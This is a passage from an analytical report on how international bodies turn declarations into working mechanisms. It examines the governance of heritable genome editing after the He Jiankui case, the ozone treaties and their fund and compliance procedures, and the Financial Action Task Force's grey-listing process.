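The Chinese state did have such powers and began investigating immediately. On 30 December 2019 the Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports a sentence of three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Prosecutors showed that the team had forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. Two of the women became pregnant and gave birth to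 three children.

The case reflects badly on the 2015 statement. The *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018), from the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of heritable editing, pointed out that He Jiankui had ignored the 2015 condition about societal consensus. But Chinese guidelines also prohibited reproductive editing at the time, and they did not stop the experiment either (*The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* reviews the evidence on the guidelines). Renzong Qiu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told the Hong Kong summit that China had no penalties for breaking such standards. China later changed its law, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely. He Jiankui has since left prison and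 continues to research gene editing, without support from the Chinese government.

### A moratorium, a registry and a panel

The scandal produced three proposals for something stronger than another statement.

In March 2019 more than a dozen scientists from seven countries asked governments to adopt a global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies, as Funk (2019) reported in *Top Scientists Call for Moratorium Blocking Gene-Edited Babies*. Two of them, Eric Lander and Françoise Baylis, had been on the Washington committee. The moratorium would be temporary and would not cover laboratory research or somatic treatment, according to the Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*. Governments did not adopt it. Within a week of the request, a new expert committee at the World Health Organization (WHO) declined to call for a moratorium, and in 2020 an international commission convened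 by the academies did not advocate one either.

The WHO, the United Nations' health agency, had set up its committee in December 2018. At its first meeting, the committee asked for a global registry of research and wanted funders to make registration binding, according to New (2019) in *WHO Human Gene Editing Expert Group*. This was the closest anyone came to the link between advice and grants that had given the 1975 recommendations their force. In July 2019, the WHO's director-general declared that clinical use would be irresponsible for the time being, giving the summits' position the backing of an intergovernmental body.

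The registry exists and, according to the WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry*, draws on data that national and regional trial registries already collect. Its pilot phase covers both somatic and heritable clinical trials. A second phase would add laboratory research on embryos, but the WHO still describes that phase in the future tense. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (Borham, Elgarhy and colleagues, 2026) counts 93 gene editing studies registered since 2015, 48 of them since 2021. It also notes that registration is voluntary and that no independent body audits compliance.

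On the five-part test, the registry has a mandate, a host organisation with staff, and recurring work, so it is a mechanism for collecting data, but a poor one for checking conduct. The WHO committee called failure to register "a fundamental violation of the principle of responsible stewardship of science", but attached no penalty to it. A researcher who forges an ethics certificate is unlikely to register. The committee conceded in 2021 that publicity would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists (Medical Xpress, *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research*, 2021).

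The committee finished its work that July with a governance framework and nine sets of recommendations, including a confidential system for reporting unsafe or unethical research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, found the recommendations eminently reasonable but called the framework "less a framework than a delicatessen", from which readers could pick useful approaches. The last recommendation, as listed by the biotechnology magazine GEN, was that the WHO review progress within three years. This was the one step that would have compared what governments did with what the committee advised. Borham and colleagues found no published review by the end of 2025.

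The third proposal came from the International Commission, which the two US academies and the Royal Society formed after the Hong Kong summit. Its 18 members, from 10 countries, tried to define the pathway that the summit had asked for. *Heritable Genome Editing Not Yet Ready to Be Tried Safely and Effectively* (Lowry and Matthews-King, 2020) summarises their report. The commission recommended that any country that allowed heritable editing should at first limit it to serious single-gene diseases, and to couples with little or no other chance of having an unaffected child of their own. Before any pregnancy, an embryo biopsy should find the intended edit in every sampled cell and no unintended edits. Doctors should follow the children into adulthood.

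The commission also wanted an International Scientific Advisory Panel to assess the evidence continuously and review the results of any approved use. It wanted a second international body to advise before anyone moved on to new kinds of use. But the commission assigned nobody to create or pay for either one. In March 2023, the London committee still wrote that governance frameworks for heritable editing "are not in place".

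The commission's report was at least as precise as the Asilomar statement, so precision was not enough to produce a mechanism. The commission addressed its proposals to the world in general, whereas the 1975 proposals went to a committee with the job of writing rules. A more charitable explanation for the missing panel is that it only had to exist before the first clinical use, which no regulator was close to approving. But a panel that starts work only when a country is ready to proceed would have little time to influence the decision.

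### New calls and new companies

The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, an academic network, rather than the academies, held the next summit in the series in Boston in May 2025. One of its directors, Benjamin Hurlbut, had criticised Asilomar as a model of scientific self-regulation. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns* describes a meeting with a broad range of experts. This broadened the discussion, but the summit still produced a declaration. Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* reports that it ended with a call for a charter on emerging technologies and human dignity.

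In the same month, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists more practical measures than the summit statements did, including stronger legal prohibitions, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricted access to equipment and materials. The organisations have their own interest in a moratorium, since many of their members develop somatic treatments and a scandal over edited babies could damage the whole field. That interest may make the members more willing to act on the advice, and it does not make the advice wrong. In November 2025 the group repeated its position and asked regulators, funders and journal editors to deny recognition to anyone who went ahead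 outside the rules, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

The November statement responded to news of commercial projects. Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, had announced a company called Manhattan Project that summer, and NPR (2025) described it as the first to say publicly that it would try to develop gene-edited babies. Undark (2026) names two others with similar ambitions, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Tie's company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and Tie started another in New York, Origin Genomics. It promises to work under an independent ethics board and to correct genes that cause severe inherited diseases. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that in September the company was testing its technology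 on cells and hoped to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks.

The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) covers laboratory work on human embryos with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without breaking the strand. This newer method may make it possible to engineer embryos. All three summit committees relied heavily on the safety objection, which could therefore weaken before anyone has settled the social objections.

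### Academies without levers, and the reply from national law

The summit committees could not license a fertility clinic, approve a trial or withdraw a grant. They acknowledged in 2015 that each nation has the authority to regulate activity in its own territory, but they addressed their main institutional request to the academies, which lack that authority. No single funder had the position in genome editing that the NIH had held in 1975. Grant rules also would not bind a start-up that raises its own money, so regulators are the useful partners for privately financed work.

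One reply, supported by good evidence, is that the summits did not need a mechanism because national laws already restricted reproductive genome editing. A panel in Hong Kong compared China, France, India, Japan, Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong, and all seven had prohibited reproductive use. Germany, France and Italy have criminal penalties, according to Borham and colleagues, while Britain allows research on embryos under strict oversight but bans clinical use. A Chinese court imprisoned He Jiankui, and the Peking University researcher Wei Wensheng called the sentences "definitely a deterrent" to similar misconduct in China, in Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*.

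Sources differ on how many countries have such laws. AFP's *WHO launches genetic research register after designer-baby scandal* (2019) counted about 30 with legislation that directly or indirectly barred all clinical use, while ISCT describes heritable editing as illegal in most jurisdictions. Part of the gap is probably due to whether guidelines like those China had in 2018 are counted. The He Jiankui case is a reason not to treat such guidelines as equivalent to criminal law.

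National rules can also change quickly. South Africa's research ethics council issued guidelines in 2024 that anticipated possible clinical use, then revoked them in July 2025 after academic criticism. In the United States, a clause attached to legislation prevents the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing applications for heritable editing. NPR reports that some observers think the restrictions could loosen under the Trump administration, which favours deregulation and supports fertility treatment. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which are meant to give patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal prohibitions. American courts and regulators would decide whether that route is open, and the summit statements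 contain no rule for them to apply.

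## The ozone negotiations, from Vienna to Montreal and London

Unlike the academies behind the genome editing summits, which could not regulate clinics, the governments that negotiated over the ozone layer could regulate their own chemical companies. For years they disagreed about whether to do so, and their first treaty, in 1985, restricted no chemicals. Within five years they had agreed to end production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, created a fund to help poorer countries do the same, and set up a committee to deal with members that fell behind on their commitments.

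The ozone negotiations concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids because they are stable and do not burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability would let CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and free chlorine that destroys ozone. Stratospheric ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and crop damage. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) opened treaty talks in 1982.

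### Vienna, 1985: a convention without controls

Thirty-six states took part in the closing conference in Vienna in March 1985, according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985). They adopted a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and a procedure for adding specific rules later. Its central duty was to take "appropriate measures" against activities that harm the ozone layer, and each government could decide which measures were appropriate.

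Negotiators had tried to add a protocol on CFCs and failed. The United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, which the United States had largely done in 1978. The European Community, whose factories had spare capacity, wanted a ceiling on production capacity. Each side's proposal would have required little change from its own companies but a good deal from the other side's.

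The convention required members to cooperate in research, share data and report the measures they took. It also created a conference of the parties, which would meet regularly to review the science and adopt protocols, and a secretariat, run at first by UNEP, which would prepare the meetings and write reports. On the five-part test, this provided a mandate, a recurring task and some information about conduct. Money was uncertain because UNEP's head offered only to contribute to the costs for two or three years, if funds allowed. The convention imposed no specific obligations and set no penalties.

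A resolution outside the treaty did most to bring about the next agreement. It asked UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, to convene a working group on a CFC protocol, called for a workshop on the costs and effects of controls, and authorised a diplomatic conference "if possible in 1987". *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on chief American negotiator Richard Benedick's book of the same name, describes how the United States and its allies introduced the resolution at the last moment. European industry opposed it and many governments were unenthusiastic. It passed with help from Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands, and pressure from Tolba.

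None of these steps had to wait for ratification of the convention, which entered into force only in September 1988, a year after governments had signed the protocol that was supposed to follow it. The resolution did not require any government to accept controls, but it gave a named official a task and a target date, which most summit texts do not.

### Workshops, a chairman's draft and pressure at home

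The workshop met in two parts in 1986, in Rome in May and in Leesburg, Virginia, in September. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) lists federations of refrigeration, frozen food, aerosol and foam companies among those present. The participants elected Benedick chairman. At Leesburg they compared control strategies without having to defend a national position. The Foreign Service Journal's *Climate Change Negotiations* (2010) says the meeting helped persuade sceptical companies that the threat was real. UNEP then passed the report to the working group as background for the formal talks, which began in December.

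The United States opened those talks by proposing a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent, while the European Community wanted little more than a freeze. In the spring and summer of 1987, Tolba met privately with the heads of the main delegations and produced compromise texts in the chair's name, instead of the usual draft full of square brackets. Delegations could respond to a complete bargain without having proposed any of its concessions themselves, and relatively few disputes remained when the text reached Montreal in September.

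American CFC producers faced the prospect of national rules that their foreign competitors would escape. The Clean Air Act, as amended in 1977, required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate substances that it could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency for failing to act on CFCs, and the settlement set 1987 deadlines for a decision.

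The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry trade group, had played down the danger by arguing that the science was uncertain (Roosevelt Institute for American Studies, *Policy Workshop 2025*, 2025). In September 1986 the Alliance changed course and accepted a limit on the growth of global CFC production capacity. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits the same month.

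DuPont's interest in a treaty grew as regulation and scientific evidence made it harder to keep selling CFCs without limits. The timing only partly supports the popular explanation that the company had substitutes ready and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. DuPont had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded, and in 1986 it supported a cap, not an end to production. In early March 1988 it still refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. It announced a phase-out later that month, after a scientific panel had reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont probably did prefer a global rule to an American one, and it could expect to do better than smaller rivals in a market for new chemicals.

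The American government was also divided. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes backstage debates in an administration that generally opposed regulation, though President Reagan eventually backed the negotiators. Benedick later argued that American leadership was vital. He had led the delegation himself, and his view gives less weight to Tolba and the smaller European states, but no other government combined such a large CFC industry with such an ambitious proposal.

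### The 1987 Protocol, provision by provision

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The original text has 20 short articles and a one-page list of chemicals in the British government's edition, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (HMSO, 1990).

**Chemicals.** The list covered only five CFCs and three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. It omitted other known threats, including carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform. Each chemical had a rating for its power to destroy ozone compared with CFC-11, such as 0.6 for CFC-115 and 10 for halon-1301. A country multiplied each quantity by its rating and added up the results, so 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 100 tonnes of CFC-115 counted as 160. The limit applied to the total for each group, so a country could start by cutting whichever CFC was cheapest to give up.

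Under the Montreal Protocol, each country measured its cuts against its own production and consumption in 1986. That year had almost ended when the formal talks began, so countries had little chance to raise output to gain a larger allowance. CFC consumption had to return to the 1986 level from July 1989, then fall to 80 per cent of it from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. The protocol only froze halon levels, starting in 1992.

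The negotiators reversed the usual burden of agreement by making the 50 per cent cut automatic. Stopping it would take a vote by two thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two thirds of the group's consumption, so a single objector could not block it.

The Montreal Protocol let producers exceed their limits by 10 to 15 per cent of 1986 output to supply developing countries or to consolidate factories. A clause on plants already under construction suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new plants. Members of the European Community could meet their consumption limits jointly.

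The Montreal Protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 of the chemicals it controlled.

**Trade with non-parties.** Within a year of the Montreal Protocol taking effect, parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties. Bans on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, were to follow. The parties would also study whether to restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC-113. A non-party could avoid the bans if a meeting of the parties found that it complied with the controls and had supplied data.

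A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each control by ten years, provided it stayed below that limit. The concession was generous enough to endanger the treaty. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people, so if their use had grown to the limit, they would have consumed about 570,000 tonnes a year. Halving world consumption of the listed CFCs, which was roughly 1.1 million tonnes, would have saved about the same amount.

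The Montreal Protocol required its parties to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and expert panels had to review the science, technology and economics before each reassessment. The parties could then tighten the limits on listed chemicals through an adjustment. They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, two thirds of those voting could adopt the adjustment, provided they represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. An adjustment bound all parties, including those that had voted against it, and took effect six months after formal notice without new ratification. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it.

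**Reporting and non-compliance.** Every party had to send the secretariat its annual production, import and export figures within nine months of the end of the year. The negotiators left the parties to decide at their first meeting how to treat violators. Consequences for members were thus the least developed of the test's five parts in 1987.

### How the starting rule and the trade rules worked together

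The Protocol used both devices from the ten-state example, a penalty on outsiders and a starting rule, but it measured participation by consumption as well as by the number of states.

The United States and the European Community together consumed more than half of the world's CFCs. The Protocol's entry into force depended on the ratifying countries' share of consumption as well as their number, so eleven small countries could not bring it into force. If either the United States or the Community stayed out, nearly everyone else would have to join. American companies therefore had some assurance that their government would not cut production under the Protocol while Europe carried on. The ratification dates are consistent with this. Mexico ratified first, in March 1988, and the United States followed in April. The eleventh ratification arrived on 17 October, but several of the largest European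 consumers had not yet joined. The Community and seven of its member states ratified together on 16 December. By the end of the month, 29 states and the Community had ratified.

The same threshold also set a minimum on how much of the market a non-party would lose. Since the parties would represent at least two thirds of consumption, a non-party that exported CFCs would lose access to most of the world market as soon as the import bans took effect. The bans on products would then threaten countries that exported refrigerators or air conditioners.

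A rule on counting exports discouraged parties from supplying non-parties. A country's consumption was its production plus imports minus exports, but from January 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. Suppose a country made 100 units in 1986, used 80 and sold 20 to a non-party. Its baseline is 80, and the first cut limits its consumption to 64. If it keeps selling 20 units to the non-party, it can use only 44 at home instead of 64.

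The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions were central to the treaty's success. The threat to impose them was also credible, because the parties had a reason to carry it out. Factories moving to countries outside the treaty would have undone the parties' own efforts. The evidence is partly indirect. A threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so it is hard to tell which states joined to protect their trade and which joined for other reasons.

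The threat was weakest against countries that could make CFCs for a large home market. China and India did not sign in 1987. They planned to supply refrigerators to hundreds of millions of households and saw no reason to pay more for new chemicals to solve a problem that richer countries had caused. The Protocol promised technical help but did not specify how much money would be provided or who would provide it.

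### London, 1990: faster cuts and a fund

By the time the parties met in London in June 1990, scientists had shown that chlorine from CFCs and similar chemicals was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, a severe thinning that returned every southern spring. The new expert panels had also reported that industry could replace CFCs faster than the negotiators had assumed. The parties used the adjustment procedure to turn the 50 per cent cut into a phase-out, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they chose an earlier phase-out date.

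| Meeting | CFCs on the original list | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50 per cent cut from mid-1998 | Freeze from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 2000, except essential uses |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996, except essential uses | Phase-out by 1994, except essential uses |

These dates applied to industrialised countries. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much of the credit for the speed to the technology panels. Engineers from companies that used CFCs served on the panels, exchanged solutions and told governments which uses they could end. A firm that hoped for an exemption had to defend its claim before people who understood its processes.

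In London, the parties also amended the protocol to cover carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and ten more CFCs. To win over developing countries, they created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $240 million if China and India joined. The American government at first opposed a new fund, but changed its position weeks before the meeting. The parties wrote into the text that the arrangement sets no precedent for other environmental problems, which reassured those who feared similar demands over climate change.

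The fund pays "agreed incremental costs". If a refrigerator factory must buy new equipment to stop using CFCs, for example, the fund covers the extra cost of switching but not the factory's ordinary investment. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries sit on its executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the money alone. UNEP, the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization and the World Bank carry out the projects, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains.

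The parties also changed the voting rule for adjustments to require majorities of both groups, instead of votes from parties accounting for half of all consumption. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Their decisions support the view that trade restrictions alone would not have been enough, though both countries knew by then that the main suppliers planned to abandon CFCs.

### What happens when a party falls short

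The London meeting adopted a provisional non-compliance procedure, which the parties made permanent in 1992. A party can report another party or itself, and the secretariat can raise a case from the annual data. An Implementation Committee of ten parties examines the causes and recommends a response to the full meeting. The meeting can provide technical and financial assistance, issue a formal caution, or suspend a party's rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade.

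Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 it announced, together with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production and needed more time and money. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia's factories lacked the capital to convert. The committee treated the statement as Russia reporting its own non-compliance.

That December the parties decided that Russia was likely to be in breach. They linked international assistance to regular reports on its progress and restricted where it could export the chemicals. Russia objected to the trade restrictions, but the parties adopted the decision anyway. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, paid for conversions at companies that used CFCs. In 1998 donor governments agreed through the World Bank to help pay for closing the factories that made them.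 Russia ended production in December 2000.

Russia had missed its deadline by almost five years, and smugglers had meanwhile sold Russian CFCs in the West. A simple penalty would probably have achieved less, since Russia could have left the treaty and kept its factories open. The procedure worked because the committee could offer money in return for a schedule and check the schedule against reports, and because the government was willing to admit the problem.

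### The CFC-11 emissions that nobody reported

A more difficult test came after developing countries ended CFC production in 2010. In 2018 scientists at NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, found that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, after 2012. Official figures showed almost no production anywhere, so somebody was probably making it secretly.

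The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who acknowledged using CFC-11. In 2019 an international team used measurements from South Korea and Japan and wind models to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The parties asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate, and China inspected factories, prosecuted offenders and expanded its monitoring. Global emissions dropped from about 70,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018 to about 52,000 in 2019.

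Atmospheric measurements detected the violation, and it was partly luck that two stations were downwind of the source. The Protocol's reporting system missed it because a government cannot report production it does not know about and may not report production it wants to hide. The parties never formally found China in breach, but the treaty provided a standing meeting where the evidence could be raised and panels that could test it. China had also accepted a ban under the treaty and international money to carry it out. Beyond that, the response probably depended mostly on publicity and the Chinese government's own enforcement.

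The same weakness was evident in November 2026, when the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and discussed a persistent gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to share observational data voluntarily and asked for more analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, or on measures against illegal trade. Even an effective mechanism can produce weak texts when its members must fund closer scrutiny of themselves.

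### Results by 2026

The ozone treaties were the first in United Nations history that every member state ratified, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history. The Vienna Convention reached universal membership on 16 September 2009, with 196 parties (Ozone Secretariat, *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 2009). By 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls.

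The ozone layer recovers slowly because the chemicals that destroy it last for decades. According to WMO, the UN's weather agency, the 2022 scientific assessment found that ozone was expected to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continue. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

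The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in over two decades, according to WMO (2026), while a strong polar vortex made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of measurements. NOAA (2026) quotes an estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. The amount of those chemicals over the Antarctic is a better indicator, and it has fallen by about a third since 2000 relative to levels before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

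Some emissions escape the phase-out because companies are still allowed to use controlled chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other products. According to new research covered in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), rising feedstock emissions and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

The parties have also extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which many companies adopted in place of CFCs. HFCs spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires countries to reduce them in stages, and 164 parties had ratified it by September 2025. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid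 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Because the Protocol already had a secretariat, fund and reporting system, extending it was much easier than negotiating a new treaty would have been.

The fund has paid out billions of dollars since 1991, but for 2027–2029 the parties agreed on only $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years. The new sum includes $335 million carried over. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the technology and economic panel had estimated a need for $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The Ozone Secretariat describes the agreed sum as adequate, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate whose lower end is nearly twice as high. Donors pointed to unspent money, and it is not yet clear whether projects will slow down.

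### Was ozone an easy problem?

Many observers doubt that the Montreal Protocol holds lessons for other risks, because a few companies made CFCs, they found substitutes, and the benefits of controls far exceeded the costs. These observers argue that almost any competent negotiation would have succeeded. Judging this objection fairly requires separating what negotiators knew between 1985 and 1987 from what became clear afterwards.

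Governments knew that CFC production was concentrated. Fewer than twenty large companies made most of the world's supply, so governments could measure output at the factory instead of policing millions of refrigerators. This helps to explain why annual reports and a trade ban were practical. But concentration alone doesn't explain why governments agreed to controls at Montreal, because production was just as concentrated in 1985, when they agreed on none at Vienna.

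Substitutes were much less certain. Companies had already replaced CFCs in most American spray cans, and the same change in Europe could supply a large part of the first cuts. For refrigerators, foam and electronics, the candidates were expensive or had not yet passed toxicity tests. In 1986 producers said they might need five years or more to develop new chemicals, and needed regulation to justify the investment. In 1987 a 50 per cent cut looked difficult but possible. Nobody could show that a complete phase-out was affordable, and the treaty did not require one. The adjustment procedure let governments wait for that evidence, and the announced cuts gave companies a reason to develop substitutes.

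The science was also less settled than it appears in hindsight. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1984 its estimate had fallen to between 2 and 4 per cent. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, and public concern increased as a result. But researchers confirmed the hole's cause only after governments had signed the Protocol, and the negotiators based the controls on models of global depletion that had not predicted the hole. The hole cannot by itself explain the 1987 agreement, though it explains much of what followed in London.

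The objection is strongest on costs and benefits, at least for the United States. Barrett reports that the EPA's analysis of the Protocol put American benefits through 2165 at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, and costs at $21 billion. Even if the United States had acted alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion. These figures depend heavily on how the agency valued lives more than a century ahead, but costs would have to be more than 60 times the estimate to make even unilateral action a bad choice. Reagan's economic advisers reached a similarly favourable conclusion in 1987. For the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, ozone was therefore not the kind of problem in which every state does best by staying out.

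The United States had an interest in an agreement, which weakens any claim that good design alone produced the treaty. Agreement would be much harder on a risk where the leading power expected to lose by acting or could not estimate its gains. But the design still mattered, because favourable interests explain American support better than they explain how China, India and Russia came to stop making CFCs. American benefits were more than twice as high if others joined, and poor countries with growing demand for refrigerators faced a very different calculation. The trade rules, the grace period and the fund were aimed at those countries, and the adjustment procedure let the parties turn partial cuts into a phase-out without another round of ratification.

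## Two financial bodies created by communiqué: the FATF and the Financial Stability Board

Two of the most active bodies in international finance began with summit texts that, unlike the Montreal Protocol, did not need ratification. In 1989 G7 leaders called for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, in one item of a long communiqué. The G20's Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the regulation of banks and markets, also began with a summit text. In 2026 both bodies were still reviewing their members and publishing the results.

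### A task force with nine months to report

The G7 leaders' declaration, issued in Paris in July 1989, has 56 numbered paragraphs on subjects from ozone to floods in Bangladesh. Many assigned no specific task to anyone. On climate change, the leaders wrote that "new instruments may be contemplated". They wanted a report on the state of the oceans, but left it to "relevant bodies of the United Nations" and set no deadline.

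Their paragraph on drugs was more specific. In the American Presidency Project's copy, the leaders resolved to convene a task force on money laundering, the practice of disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. The task force would assess what governments were already doing to keep launderers out of the banking system and consider further measures. France would call the first meeting, and the task force would report by April 1990.

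The leaders gave up little by agreeing to this, since they did not have to accept a permanent body or the task force's conclusions in advance. The task force met its deadline. According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, it published its report on 19 April 1990, and experts from 15 countries and four international institutions contributed.

The report made forty recommendations, including that governments make money laundering a crime and that banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. At their next summit, in Houston, the G7 leaders endorsed the recommendations and extended the task force for a year. Governments kept renewing it for limited terms until 2019, when ministers gave it an open-ended mandate. Governments also kept giving it work with deadlines. In 1998, the G7 finance ministers asked it for recommendations on offshore financial centres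 in time for the following year's summit in Cologne.

The United States had a particular reason to want the task force, because it had made money laundering a crime in 1986 and officials soon realised that this would put American banks at a disadvantage if other countries did not do the same. Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gave this account in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center.

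The FATF has its offices at the OECD in Paris (*G-7 Ministers Welcome New Anti-Money Laundering Standards*), so governments did not have to build it a headquarters. Lawfare puts the FATF's size at 65 people. It has about forty members, and regional bodies that apply the same standards extend its network to more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2026).

### How a country gets on and off the grey list

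The FATF uses mutual evaluations, a form of peer review, to check whether countries meet its standards. Experts from other governments and international bodies study a country's laws, visit the country and draft a report, which the members debate in a plenary meeting. The evaluators grade the country's laws against each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant, and separately grade how well its system works in practice. A new round began in late 2025 and will take almost six years. Rich members are evaluated too, and in 2026 the plenary adopted reports on Austria, Italy, Singapore, Canada and Türkiye. Countries now also receive a roadmap with deadlines for the main improvements, according to FATF (2026).

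A country with poor grades can end up on one of two public lists. The process for placing a country on the "grey list", officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", has four steps.

1. Bad enough grades make a country eligible for closer review. Under criteria that FATF (2024) announced that October, priority goes to FATF members, most high-income countries, and countries with financial sectors larger than $10 billion. The FATF generally passes over the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk.
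2. The country has an observation period, normally a year, to fix the problems before the FATF decides whether to list it.
3. If it makes too little progress, its government makes a high-level political commitment to an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF publishes its name. The FATF updates the lists three times a year.
4. When the plenary judges that the country has largely completed the plan, a team visits to check that the reforms are under way and that the government still supports them. The plenary can then remove it.

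Monaco made its commitment in June 2024. Two years later, FATF (2026) credited it with seizing more suspected criminal property, staffing its financial intelligence unit and asking other countries more often to seize assets abroad. After a visit, the FATF removed Monaco from its grey list on 30 October 2026, together with Côte d'Ivoire, Bulgaria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Côte d'Ivoire had taken two years, Bulgaria three and the Democratic Republic of the Congo four. Haiti made its commitment in 2021 and has since missed all its deadlines. Reuters reported that Vietnam also remained on the list in October, with a warning about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

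The "black list" is for countries that have serious failings and do not cooperate. In 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to have banks apply extra scrutiny to business with Myanmar.

### Banks as enforcers

The FATF does not ask for any penalty against grey-listed countries. It says that it does not call for extra checks on them, and that its standards do not envisage banks cutting off whole classes of customers. Governments still work hard to get off the list. Morse argues in a book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, and an earlier article, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), that they do so because private banks impose the penalty.

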